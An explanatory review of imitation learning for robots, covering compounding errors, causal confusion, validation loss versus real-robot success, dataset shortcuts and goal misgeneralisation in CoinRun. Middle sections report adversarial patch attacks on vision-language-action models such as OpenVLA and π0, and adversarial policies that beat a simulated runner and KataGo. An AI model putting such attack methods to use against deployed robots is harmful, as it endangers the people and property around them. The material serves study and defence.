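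Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous quantities, such as forces or joint angles. They give a simplified example with one dimension. Let x be the robot's distance from the demonstrated path and a its action, and suppose that

next x = s · 1.05x + a

where s is either +1 or −1 and the learner doesn't know which. The demonstrator never leaves the path, so x is always 0 in the demonstrations and they give no information about s. Close to the path, a smooth policy acts roughly as a = kx for some number k. Each step then multiplies the deviation by k + 1.05 if s is +1, or by k − 1.05 if s is −1. Whatever k is, at least one of these has a size of 1.05 or more. In that case a deviation of 0.001 grows to at least 0.13 after 100 steps and, if nothing limits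 it, to 17 after 200.

The system in this example drifts away from the path even if the robot does nothing. The main theorem is more surprising because it covers systems that settle down when left alone. Any smooth policy that copies the demonstrator well must destabilise one of two such systems, and the demonstrations don't show which of the two the robot is in.

The two results differ mainly in whether a policy can match the demonstrator exactly. A policy that chooses between "left" and "right" can make the same choice as the demonstrator at every step of a run, but one that outputs a steering angle will almost always be slightly off. Nearly every run then contains a disagreement, which makes the bound of Foster and colleagues useless.

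| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching the demonstrator | Exact match is possible | Only a close match is possible |
| Measure of error | Chance of any disagreement in a run | Average distance between actions |
| Policies considered | A set that includes the demonstrator's | Smooth, reacting only to the current state, with the same noise everywhere |
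| Effect of longer tasks | None if the total reward is bounded | Exponential growth in the worst case |

Both results are limited in scope. Foster and colleagues tested imitators with the same architecture as the demonstrator's network, so an exact copy was available. If no available policy matches the demonstrator, the shortfall can again grow with task length. It did so on a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complex network.

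The exponential result proves that some systems are hard, but a given robot may not be one of them. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the performance gap between a simulated walker with continuous actions and its demonstrator did not grow on longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the path and the demonstrator's corrections keep the robot stable.

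Action chunking can also limit accumulated error. The policy predicts several actions and carries them out before it uses a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, in systems that settle by themselves, long enough chunks keep this error bounded however long the task is. During a chunk the policy can't react wrongly to its own deviation, so the deviation shrinks as the system settles. For systems that don't settle by themselves, Simchowitz and colleagues show that there are tasks on which every method that learns from demonstrations alone fails.

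### When seeing more makes a policy worse

Closed-loop control also creates a kind of shortcut that classifiers seldom face. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, rather than learning to brake for pedestrians as it would have to if it saw only the road.

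Suppose a driver brakes once in every 1,000 frames of video, for 20 frames, and the brake light follows one frame behind the pedal. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on gets two of every 1,000 frames wrong: the one where braking starts and the one just after it ends. It is therefore 99.8% accurate on held-out demonstrations. On the road, the policy never brakes, because the light comes on only after it has braked.

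Testing on new roads would not expose the problem if a person were still driving. The light predicts braking because a hazard ahead made the driver brake a moment earlier, so *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden common cause of the light and the braking. Once the policy is driving, a hazard no longer turns the light on.

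De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, with and without information about the previous action. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, seeing the number lowered the loss on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play.

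They found the same pattern in earlier results by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving a policy the car's recent path improved its predictions of held-out driving, but nearly halved the distance it drove and raised its average number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5, though the collision counts varied a lot. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since it would have made the held-out predictions worse.

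To find which inputs caused the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then tried different subsets in the environment and kept those that earned the most reward. In the two control tasks, tens of runs were enough to identify the right inputs. A forecaster can list inputs that might mislead a policy by searching the demonstrations for ones that record the previous action. To learn whether the policy relies on one of them, someone has to change that input or let the policy act.

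### Low prediction error, failed task

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured how well a policy's error on held-out demonstrations predicts its success on a real robot. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a cheap arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. He compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 rollouts.

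Within each kind of policy, lower error went with more success, but only because both improved with more demonstrations. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations from different seeds, the error didn't predict which would do better. Across the kinds of policy, the ranking was almost reversed. The version with the lowest error, a Diffusion Policy (which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers), succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of the reversal comes from scoring the policies over different numbers of future steps, since errors grow further into the future. Two vision-language-action models allow a fairer comparison, because Cowling scored both over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their results were:

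| | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error on held-out demonstrations | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Success in all rollouts | 38% | 73% |
| Success in rollouts where the arm moved | 71% | 73% |

Almost the whole difference comes from rollouts in which SmolVLA never left its resting position. SmolVLA failed this way in 47% of its rollouts across all training sets, and the worst version of Diffusion Policy did so in 96%. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. In rollouts where the arm moved, SmolVLA's held-out error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

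The demonstrations began with a short wait before the demonstrator moved, so an arm at rest was usually still at rest a moment later. When Cowling cut the wait from the training data, success for matched Diffusion Policy runs rose from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70. The wait was visible in the data, and a forecaster who knew about causal confusion might have suspected it would cause trouble. But the other two kinds of policy, ACT and π0.5, trained on demonstrations with the same wait and always started moving.

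The choice of loss adds to the mismatch. As Diffusion Policy trained, its loss on held-out demonstrations rose up to fivefold, while the error in its actions fell by up to 29%. On the hard system that Simchowitz and colleagues built, a cloned policy's held-out loss fell throughout training while its deviation in use increased. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates a demonstration's influence on task success instead of its influence on the loss.

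### Errors that a robot can absorb

The mismatch can also help a robot, because feedback can correct errors that would count against a classifier. Suppose a gripper moves half the remaining distance towards a cup at each step, and the network misjudges the cup's position once by 10 cm. The gripper ends that step 5 cm from where a correct estimate would have put it. If the later estimates are correct, this error shrinks to 0.16 cm after five more steps. If every estimate instead has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the gripper's position settles to a standard deviation of 0.58 cm, which is better than any single estimate. But feedback doesn't correct a constant error, so if the network always places the cup 1 cm too far to the left, the gripper ends up off by the same amount.

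An average error per image doesn't distinguish these cases. Whether the robot succeeds also depends on the task. A gripper that opens to 8 cm can close around a 5 cm cup with 1.5 cm to spare on each side, so it would still grasp the cup with a constant error of 1 cm, but a robot with the same error would fail to thread a needle.

Simchowitz and colleagues give a general bound for robots that are stable under the learned policy, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Such a robot performs worse than the demonstrator by at most a fixed multiple of the policy's total error on the demonstrator's path. The multiple doesn't depend on the length of the task. But demonstrations alone may not be enough to determine whether the learned policy is stable.

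A policy may not need an up-to-date image. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on human demonstrations of 90 simulated tasks. The policies predicted a person's action best from the observation ten steps earlier, probably because people react with a delay. Policies that chose every action from an observation several steps old succeeded at least as often as policies that used action chunking. Old images would presumably hurt performance more when objects move quickly on their own.

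### When does a finding about classifiers hold for a policy?

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, so findings about which features a network learns first are plausible for policies too. A finding about how often or where a classifier fails has to meet further conditions before it says anything about a robot's success:

- **It must hold on the observations that the policy's own actions produce.** The 3/n rule, for example, applies to complete, independent rollouts. Getting 300 held-out frames right gives no bound on how often the robot will fail.
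- **The features involved must still predict the right action when the policy is in control.** A cup's outline usually does, but a brake light doesn't.
- **Small errors must stay small.** A classifier's answer is right or wrong, and a slight change in its scores usually makes no difference. A slight change in a continuous action moves the robot, so the finding carries over only if later actions or the physics of the task correct the deviation.
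- **The predicted error must affect the outcome.** A method that flags wrong outputs could raise many alarms about mistakes that the robot would have corrected a moment later. An attacker who alters a camera image likewise has to change the course of the run, not just one output.

The first condition is hard to meet when predicting how a change to the training data would affect a policy. A method such as MAGIC could in principle predict how the policy's action on a particular camera image would change if developers removed 50 demonstrations and retrained the policy. But the retrained policy might act differently several steps earlier and never see that image.

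## Do adversarial attacks and defences carry over to robots?

Feedback lets a robot correct some of its errors, so policies could be harder to attack than classifiers. But something that stays in the camera's view can disturb every action in a similar way, and feedback doesn't remove a constant error.

The first tests used policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested small changes to the input images of networks that played four Atari games. Policies from all three training algorithms were vulnerable, though those from two of the algorithms seemed more resistant. An attack designed for one policy also interfered with others trained on the same game. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found such changes about ten times as effective as random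 noise.

### Patches in the robot's view

An attacker usually can't alter every pixel a robot's camera records, but might be able to put a printed sign in front of the camera. Recent attacks on vision-language-action models therefore use an adversarial patch, which covers a small part of the image and can change that part completely.

In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) attacked three models with adversarial patches that covered 5% of the image. They tested the models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The table gives average success rates.

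| Model | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

An attacker who knows more about the model can do more damage. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a patch optimised with full access to π0-FAST, a variant of π0, made the model fail in every LIBERO run. The model failed in 14.5% of runs with no patch and 20.8% with an unoptimised one. Two existing attacks that did not use the network's internals raised the failure rate only to 26.0% and 31.3%.

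A patch made for one model can still work very well on a closely related one. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a patch computed on OpenVLA cut the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT, which is built on OpenVLA, from 98.25% to 5.75% in simulation.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested a printed patch on a real arm controlled by OpenVLA. The patch was 18 cm square and faced an overhead camera. They ran 50 trials of each task with the patch and 50 without. Success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another fell from 58% to 8%. Some of the drop may come from having an unfamiliar object in view, since even a random patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 21 percentage points in simulation, but the drops on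 the real arm were larger, at 60 and 50 points.

Feedback protects robots a little against adversarial attacks. In simulation, Wang and colleagues found that short, tightly constrained movements were harder to disrupt, because the robot could correct small deviations before finishing the movement.

The damage can also outlast the patch, because the robot has already moved by the time the patch is gone. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed the patch from simulated runs of OpenVLA-OFT two seconds after it had begun to affect the robot's actions. On a set of long tasks, only 36.2% of the runs then succeeded, although all of them would have succeeded without the patch. When the researchers instead added random errors of the same size to the robot's actions, 89.9% succeeded, and 87.0% succeeded with errors in one fixed direction. The patch must therefore do more than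 cause large errors or errors in one direction, but it is unclear from these experiments what else it does. No objects left the workspace, and the failed runs failed because the robot ran out of time.

### Opponents that follow the rules

Other agents can cause failures without altering any pixels. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied games between two simulated robots, including one in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Other researchers had already trained both players against each other for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker could affect the runner's observations only by moving its own body, and its training did not use the runner's weights.

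An ordinary blocker won 47% of the games, while the new one won 86%. The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win.

The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games, but the runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker. The opponent's position therefore works much like a non-robust feature, because it helps the runner against ordinary opponents but an adversary can exploit it.

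The attack was less reliable in a wrestling game, where a player that falls over loses. One of three victims fell over in 88% of games, but the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two.

Programs that play the board game Go have a similar weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an adversary that could beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, even when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers learned the adversary's strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

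KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the strategy appears. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the updated program against newly trained adversaries. One used a different trick to win 91% of games when KataGo was limited to 512 steps of search per move, but it won less often when KataGo searched more deeply.

A policy's win rate holds only for the mix of situations in the test. Opponents very rarely lie on the ground in ordinary games, but an adversary can do this in every game. Training an adversary can also reveal a failure mode that people can understand. A Go player can learn and repeat the adversary's winning strategy, but few people could learn anything from thousands of tiny pixel changes.

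### When a misleading image does no harm

An image change that causes large errors in a network's output may have little effect on the robot's performance. *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022) studies systems in which a network takes an image and outputs waypoints, the positions the robot should pass through. A conventional controller then plans the robot's actions using a model of its physics. The paper measures performance by a control cost J, which can include deviations from the intended path and the effort of moving.

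Suppose an aircraft is taxiing along a runway, and that

J = (error along the runway)² + 100 × (error across the runway)²

An image change that moves a waypoint 1 metre along the runway adds 1 to the cost, while one that moves it 0.3 metres sideways adds 9. An attack designed to cause the largest waypoint error would produce the first change, and training on such examples would mostly correct errors that do little harm.

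Agarwal and Chinchali therefore search for scenes that raise J itself. They use a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers n describing a scene into an image. Starting from a real scene, they look for an altered list n′ that minimises

−J(n′) + κ‖n′ − n‖²

The first term favours scenes with a high control cost. The second keeps the new scene similar to the original, and κ sets the balance between the two terms. Every stage from the scene to the cost is differentiable, so the gradient shows how to alter the scene. The search moved obstacles closer to the target for a simulated arm, and it blurred the centre line for a taxiing aircraft, much as fog would.

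The researchers added these scenes to the training data, retrained the network, and compared it with a baseline retrained on images with random changes in contrast, brightness and blur. When trained on simulated morning and afternoon images of a runway and tested on night images, the new network had an average control cost 36.2% lower than the baseline's. With unfamiliar obstacles, its cost was 33.6% lower on a simple planning task and 29.1% lower for the arm. The baseline did slightly better in familiar conditions.

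At night, the network's waypoint error was 89.2% lower than the baseline's, a much bigger improvement than in cost. This is partly because moving the aircraft has some cost even with perfect waypoints.

The night result is less impressive as a forecast because someone had already thought of night as a condition to include. The network that chose the waypoints was not trained on any night images, but the search could produce night scenes only because the researchers had trained the generative model on them.

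### Does adversarial training help a robot?

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested the standard defence for classifiers on a robot that follows a person around. One network classifies camera images of gestures that switch the robot on or off. Another turns laser distance measurements into one of seven movements. The researchers distinguish three kinds of error:

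- A transient error occurs on an isolated input, while the network handles very similar inputs correctly.
- A systematic error affects every input, as a constant offset would.
- A conditional error affects a particular region of inputs, so it can amount to a failure mode.

Researchers trained a gesture-recognition network to resist changes of up to one or two brightness steps out of 255 per pixel. They then counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot on or off in seven test scenarios.

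| Largest change in training | Accuracy on unaltered validation images | Misread gestures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 step | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 steps | 71.9% | 18 |

The 18 errors were scattered over all seven scenarios, which the researchers took as a sign of transient errors.

The laser network was trained with a stricter method related to adversarial training. It guarantees that the robot will not choose to drive forward when its readings fall in a defined danger zone, with an obstacle right in front. An ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, but an attacker could make it drive towards a large object 10 cm away. Three networks with increasingly strict guarantees were immune to this attack, but completed five, four and none of the scenarios respectively. With the two milder guarantees, the robot's failures were conditional errors, which occurred only while it was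 driving forward close to the edge of the danger zone.

Seven scenarios are too few to give precise failure rates. But the location of the conditional errors is useful to a forecaster, who can use the guarantee to decide where to look for them. The paper also proves that the average loss is at least as high outside the danger zone as inside it, but the proof nearly assumes this result by taking the training loss to be at least as high as the worst loss allowed inside the zone.

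*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, tested 456 models to find out whether larger networks, newer architectures and better training methods would stop adversarial training from reducing accuracy. In simulated driving, most networks trained without adversarial attacks completed all 200 runs in summer and winter, the seasons in their training data. No network trained against strong attacks could drive safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn, whereas Mouton and colleagues found that it usually helped classifiers on degraded medical images.

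The gesture results were more encouraging. The researchers measured accuracy under attack on images from the original collection and ordinary accuracy on newly collected images.

| Network and training | New images, no attack | Original collection, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Small vision transformer, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
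| Large vision transformer, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer, adversarial with altered weights | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The last network was trained with damaging changes to its weights as well as to the images. It was about five points less accurate on new images than the best ordinary network, but far more accurate under attack.

Lechner and colleagues concluded that, across their three tasks, the loss of accuracy still outweighed the improvements by an order of magnitude. Whether a defence is worth the lost accuracy also depends on how common attacks are. If the two columns are comparable, the large adversarially trained transformer gives more right answers than the small ordinary one once attackers alter more than about 5.5% of the images. For the two versions of ResNet-50, the break-even point is 25%. A developer might accept fewer right answers overall if failures under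 attack are more dangerous than ordinary ones.

Newer defences for vision-language-action models can reduce ordinary performance less. Xu and colleagues retrained only the part of OpenVLA that processes images, so that its output on both ordinary and patched images stays close to the original model's output on ordinary images. Success without a patch fell only from 74.7% to 73.3%, while success under their own attack rose from 0% to 34.2%. At those rates, the defence raises overall success if attackers target more than about 4% of runs. It may also help in ordinary use when something blocks part of the view, because success with a random patch rose from 53.3% to 72.9%. But these tests used familiar simulated tasks, so they don't rule out harm like that found by Lechner and colleagues in autumn driving.

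A developer may not need to repeat adversarial training for every task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, 2026) took the changes that adversarial training had made to a model's weights on some tasks and applied them to policies for other tasks. On a real robot arm attacked with printed patches, this raised the average success rate from 20.3% to 45.8%.

How soon a defence starts also matters. Wu and colleagues tested switching to an adversarially trained version of the policy while the patch was still in view. On long tasks, this version completed 48.7% of runs if it took over 0.4 seconds after the patch began to have an effect, but 21.8% if it took over after two seconds. The undefended policy completed 7.7%, and training on ordinary image distortions didn't improve on that.

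### Which parts carry over?

Vulnerability to adversarial attacks carries over from classifiers to robots. Adversarial patches sharply reduced the success of every vision-language-action model described here, and two of the experiments used real robot arms.

A classifier's accuracy under attack poorly predicts a robot's failure rate, because the robot may correct a small deviation or get stuck after an adversarial patch is gone. The failure rate also depends on the length of the task and on what the attacker knows about the model.

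The cause may be partly the same as in classifiers. The runner in the blocking game, like classifiers, relied on information that was useful but easy to manipulate. Xu and colleagues suggest that vision-language-action models have become too sensitive to the appearance of robot arms, because an arm appears in almost every training image recorded by a camera beside the robot. Their patches looked somewhat like arms. This explanation would fit the greater resistance of π0, whose early training also included images from cameras on the robot's wrist. But π0 and OpenVLA differ in many other ways, and a stronger attack defeated π0-FAST completely. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the wrist images, then attack both versions.

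Adversarial training also makes robots harder to attack, but it can create failures that the original policy didn't have. After using it, a developer therefore has to repeat both the attack and the ordinary rollouts, including some in unfamiliar conditions.

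## Do correlations in training data forecast where a policy fails?

Policies can also fail without an attacker, when a correlation in their training data stops holding. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged the enemies, so it had kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

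Anyone who knew where the coins were could have predicted that this might happen. But the levels fit at least two wrong goals, running right and running to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which one the agent had learned by letting it pass through the wall, and it kept running right in all 114 cases. The critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward, had learned a different shortcut on the same levels and gave its highest values to positions just before the wall.

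The failure is also easy to underestimate, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The first agent may only have been better at avoiding hazards. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

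### How many exceptions are enough?

Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Changing 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure rate, and changing more reduced it further. It is surprising that so few changed levels helped so much, because an agent that ignored the coin would still hit it in about half of them and so lose only about 1% of its reward in training.

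The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of exceptions from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. Agents in a game with keys and chests also needed about 10% exceptions. In the third game, where the shortcut was to go to a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough.

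The researchers also prove that training can produce a policy that always takes a shortcut, even if the shortcut fails in a few training levels. Suppose that the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and that the shortcut fails in a share α of the training levels. A policy that always takes the shortcut, but otherwise plays perfectly, gets an average reward at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this one. The proof shows only that this failure is possible, and nobody knows ε before training.

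The exceptions can be quite similar to the usual case. In the 2022 replication, agents that trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The coin's position varied in steps of 10%, so the coin was short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. But when Langosco and colleagues spread cheese over one corner region of a maze, their agent kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

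The training method also affects whether a policy fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that replay the levels on which an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so the agent can train often on exceptions that are rare in the data. The most advanced version, which was given the best possible scores, prevented the failure at every share of exceptions above zero. When it had to estimate those scores from earlier attempts, however, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Forecasting the failure therefore requires knowing how training will sample the exceptions as well as how common they are.

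### Measuring correlations in robot data

Robot recordings rarely have labels for every feature that a policy might use as a shortcut. Xing and colleagues therefore looked for signs of correlation in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings. They analysed 27 of its sub-datasets, most of which cover few tasks and scenes.

They used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each recording into a list of numbers x, scaled to length 1. The similarity of two recordings is exp(−t‖x − x′‖²), where t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. They then define:

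- **Diversity:** 1 divided by the average similarity of two recordings from the same sub-dataset.
- **Disparity:** 1 divided by the average similarity of two recordings from different sub-datasets.

A sub-dataset made up of k tight, equally common and widely separated clusters has a diversity of about k, because two random recordings fall in the same cluster with probability 1/k. Every sub-dataset was far less diverse than the ordinary image datasets that Xing and colleagues used for comparison. The sub-datasets also had little in common, with only 165 of 182,158 task instructions appearing in more than one.

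Three policies trained on the collection failed in a way that fits this pattern. In a simulator, the researchers told them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

To explain how such a collection creates shortcuts, Xing and colleagues analyse two sub-datasets of equal size. Let r be the task and s the camera viewpoint. They assume that the sub-datasets share no tasks or viewpoints, and that r and s are independent within each. The mutual information I(r, s), which measures how much the viewpoint reveals about the task, is then exactly 1 bit, because the viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from and nothing more. They divide it by the average of the two entropies:

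2I(r, s) / (H(r) + H(s)) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the sum of four entropies, one for the tasks and one for the viewpoints in each sub-dataset. The formula follows because H(r) and H(s) each equal the average of their entropies in the two sub-datasets plus 1 bit for the choice of sub-dataset, so they sum to C/2 + 2.

| Tasks in each sub-dataset | Viewpoints in each sub-dataset | Mutual information | Normalised value | Tasks still possible once the viewpoint is known |
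| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 bit | 1/3 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 1 bit | 1/3 | 1 |

With one task and one viewpoint in each group, a policy can ignore the instruction and still fit the training data perfectly. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints in each group, a policy that ignored the instruction would choose the right task at most a quarter of the time, so training favours using the instruction. However, the policy could still use the viewpoint to choose the group of tasks and the instruction to choose within that group. It would then fit the training data perfectly but do the wrong task whenever a viewpoint from one group was paired with a task from the other. The lower normalised value therefore suggests a weaker incentive to ignore the instruction, but it doesn't predict a failure rate.

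The value can also be misleading. It is again 1/3 with one task and 16 viewpoints each, even though the viewpoint then identifies the task completely. The remaining uncertainty about the task, H(r | s), distinguishes the two cases, since it is 2 bits with four tasks each and zero with one.

Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on the normalised value for sub-datasets that share some tasks and viewpoints, but the bound can be wrong. Suppose task 1 and camera A each appear in 99% of the recordings in one sub-dataset and 1% in the other, with task 2 and camera B making up the rest. Every task and camera appears in both sub-datasets, so the bound is zero, but the true value is 0.86. The proof assumes that a shared task or camera gives no information about which sub-dataset a recording comes from, which is true only if it is equally common in both. A developer could therefore bring the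 bound to zero by adding a few recordings that pair one sub-dataset's main task with the other's main camera, even though most of the correlation would remain.

### Breaking the correlation

Xing and colleagues tested their predictions on LIBERO with Diffusion Policy, π0 and MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model. Each training set combined two groups of recordings that differed in both the camera's viewpoint and the starting position of a bowl. The tests paired each group's viewpoints with the other group's bowl positions. Widening the range of viewpoints within each group, or moving the two ranges closer together, raised success from zero for all three policies. More bowl positions also helped, except with Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction. The researchers chose viewpoints near the point where each policy's behaviour changed, so the results support the direction of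 the predictions but don't show how often policies typically fail.

In another test, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced MiniVLA's success under new pairings to zero. Each task now had its own viewpoint, so task and viewpoint were no longer independent within each group. Assuming ten equally common tasks, with five covered by each of the original two viewpoints, the normalised value was 0.46 before the change. Putting the extra viewpoints into the simplified formula, 4/(C + 4), gives 0.30, which wrongly predicts an improvement. Calculating the value directly from the pairings in the training data gives 1, which correctly predicts more reliance on the shortcut.

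The researchers also tried to correct the behavior of the real arm that had learned to choose its task by the camera's position. They either added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras, or used a program to generate a view of each existing recording from the other camera's position. Human evaluators scored from 0 to 1 how clearly the arm took the shortcut.

| Training data | Success under new pairings | Shortcut score |
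| --- | --- | --- |
| Original recordings | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| With a third object | 0.75 | 0 |
| With generated views | 0.55 | 0.15 |

These rates are rough because each condition had only 10 trials. The third object came with extra demonstrations, which might have helped by themselves, but the generated views raised success without any new demonstrations.

The third object helped even though each of the original instructions still appeared with only one camera. Each camera now recorded two tasks, so its position no longer determined the task, and the policy had to use something else to choose between them. A forecaster who examined only the two original instructions would have found the same perfect correlation and predicted no change.

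The analysis of Open X-Embodiment as a whole is much less specific, since it doesn't identify which shortcuts policies learn. Xing and colleagues also couldn't measure how much the recordings vary in task-relevant ways, such as the positions of objects. A developer can therefore learn from their measurements that the collection encourages shortcuts, but not in which situations a policy will fail.

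### How much variety does a policy need?

Researchers have also tried to predict success from the amount of variety in the demonstrations, without identifying any shortcut. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), they recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on real robots. They trained policies on up to 32 environments, each with its own object, and scored them from 0 to 1 in new environments with new objects. On two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

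1 − score ≈ βN^(−α)

Here N is the number of environment-object pairs, and β and α are positive constants fitted to the results. Performance did not follow a clear power law in the number of demonstrations. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, it stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair.

The researchers then collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 pairs for two new tasks. In new environments, the policies folded towels in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged a charger in 90%. This is good evidence that the recipe works beyond the tasks used to develop it, although the researchers say harder tasks may need more demonstrations.

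They also predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99, and left this for others to test. The policy scored 0.933 with 32 pairs, so the prediction implies that doubling the number of pairs removes roughly 30% of the remaining shortfall. If α were 0.1 lower than this implies, the task would need about 2,700 pairs, and if it were 0.1 higher, about 650. The fit uses only six points and assumes that the shortfall can shrink to zero. If a shortfall of 0.01 would remain however varied the pairs were, no number of pairs would be enough.

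The power law predicts a policy's average score across new environments, but not which environments will be difficult. On the pouring task, success averaged 85% over eight new environments, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between them.

These results also show that a perfect correlation can be harmless. Each training environment had its own object, so the environment identified the object. The dependence between the two was 1, the maximum on the normalised measure of Xing and colleagues. The policies still worked in new environments with new objects, probably because each policy had only one task and gained little from recognising the room. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether a correlation would help the policy choose its actions.

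### Same data, different failures

The choice of network also affects performance. With the same demonstrations of the pouring task, a large pretrained image network scored 0.90 when the researchers adjusted all its weights, and a smaller pretrained network scored 0.66. The large network scored 0.03 when they trained it from scratch.

Xing and colleagues argue that policies trained on Open X-Embodiment should tend to follow images rather than instructions, because the sub-datasets differ more in their images than in their instructions. In a linear model, moving the groups further apart along a feature makes the model rely more on that feature after the first training step. Classifiers show a similar bias toward easily available features.

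But the preference varies between models. *When Listening Becomes Easier* compares policies trained on the same two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. The table shows percentages, averaged over three training runs, from tests with the viewpoints swapped. "Shortcut" is the share of attempts in which the arm reached for the other task's bowl position. SmolVLA-V1 is a version of SmolVLA built on a different vision-language model.

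| Model | Shortcut, ordinary training | Success, ordinary training | Shortcut, task scrubbing | Success, task scrubbing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 10 | 0 | 73 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45 | 4 | 0 | 64 |
| MiniVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| π0 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
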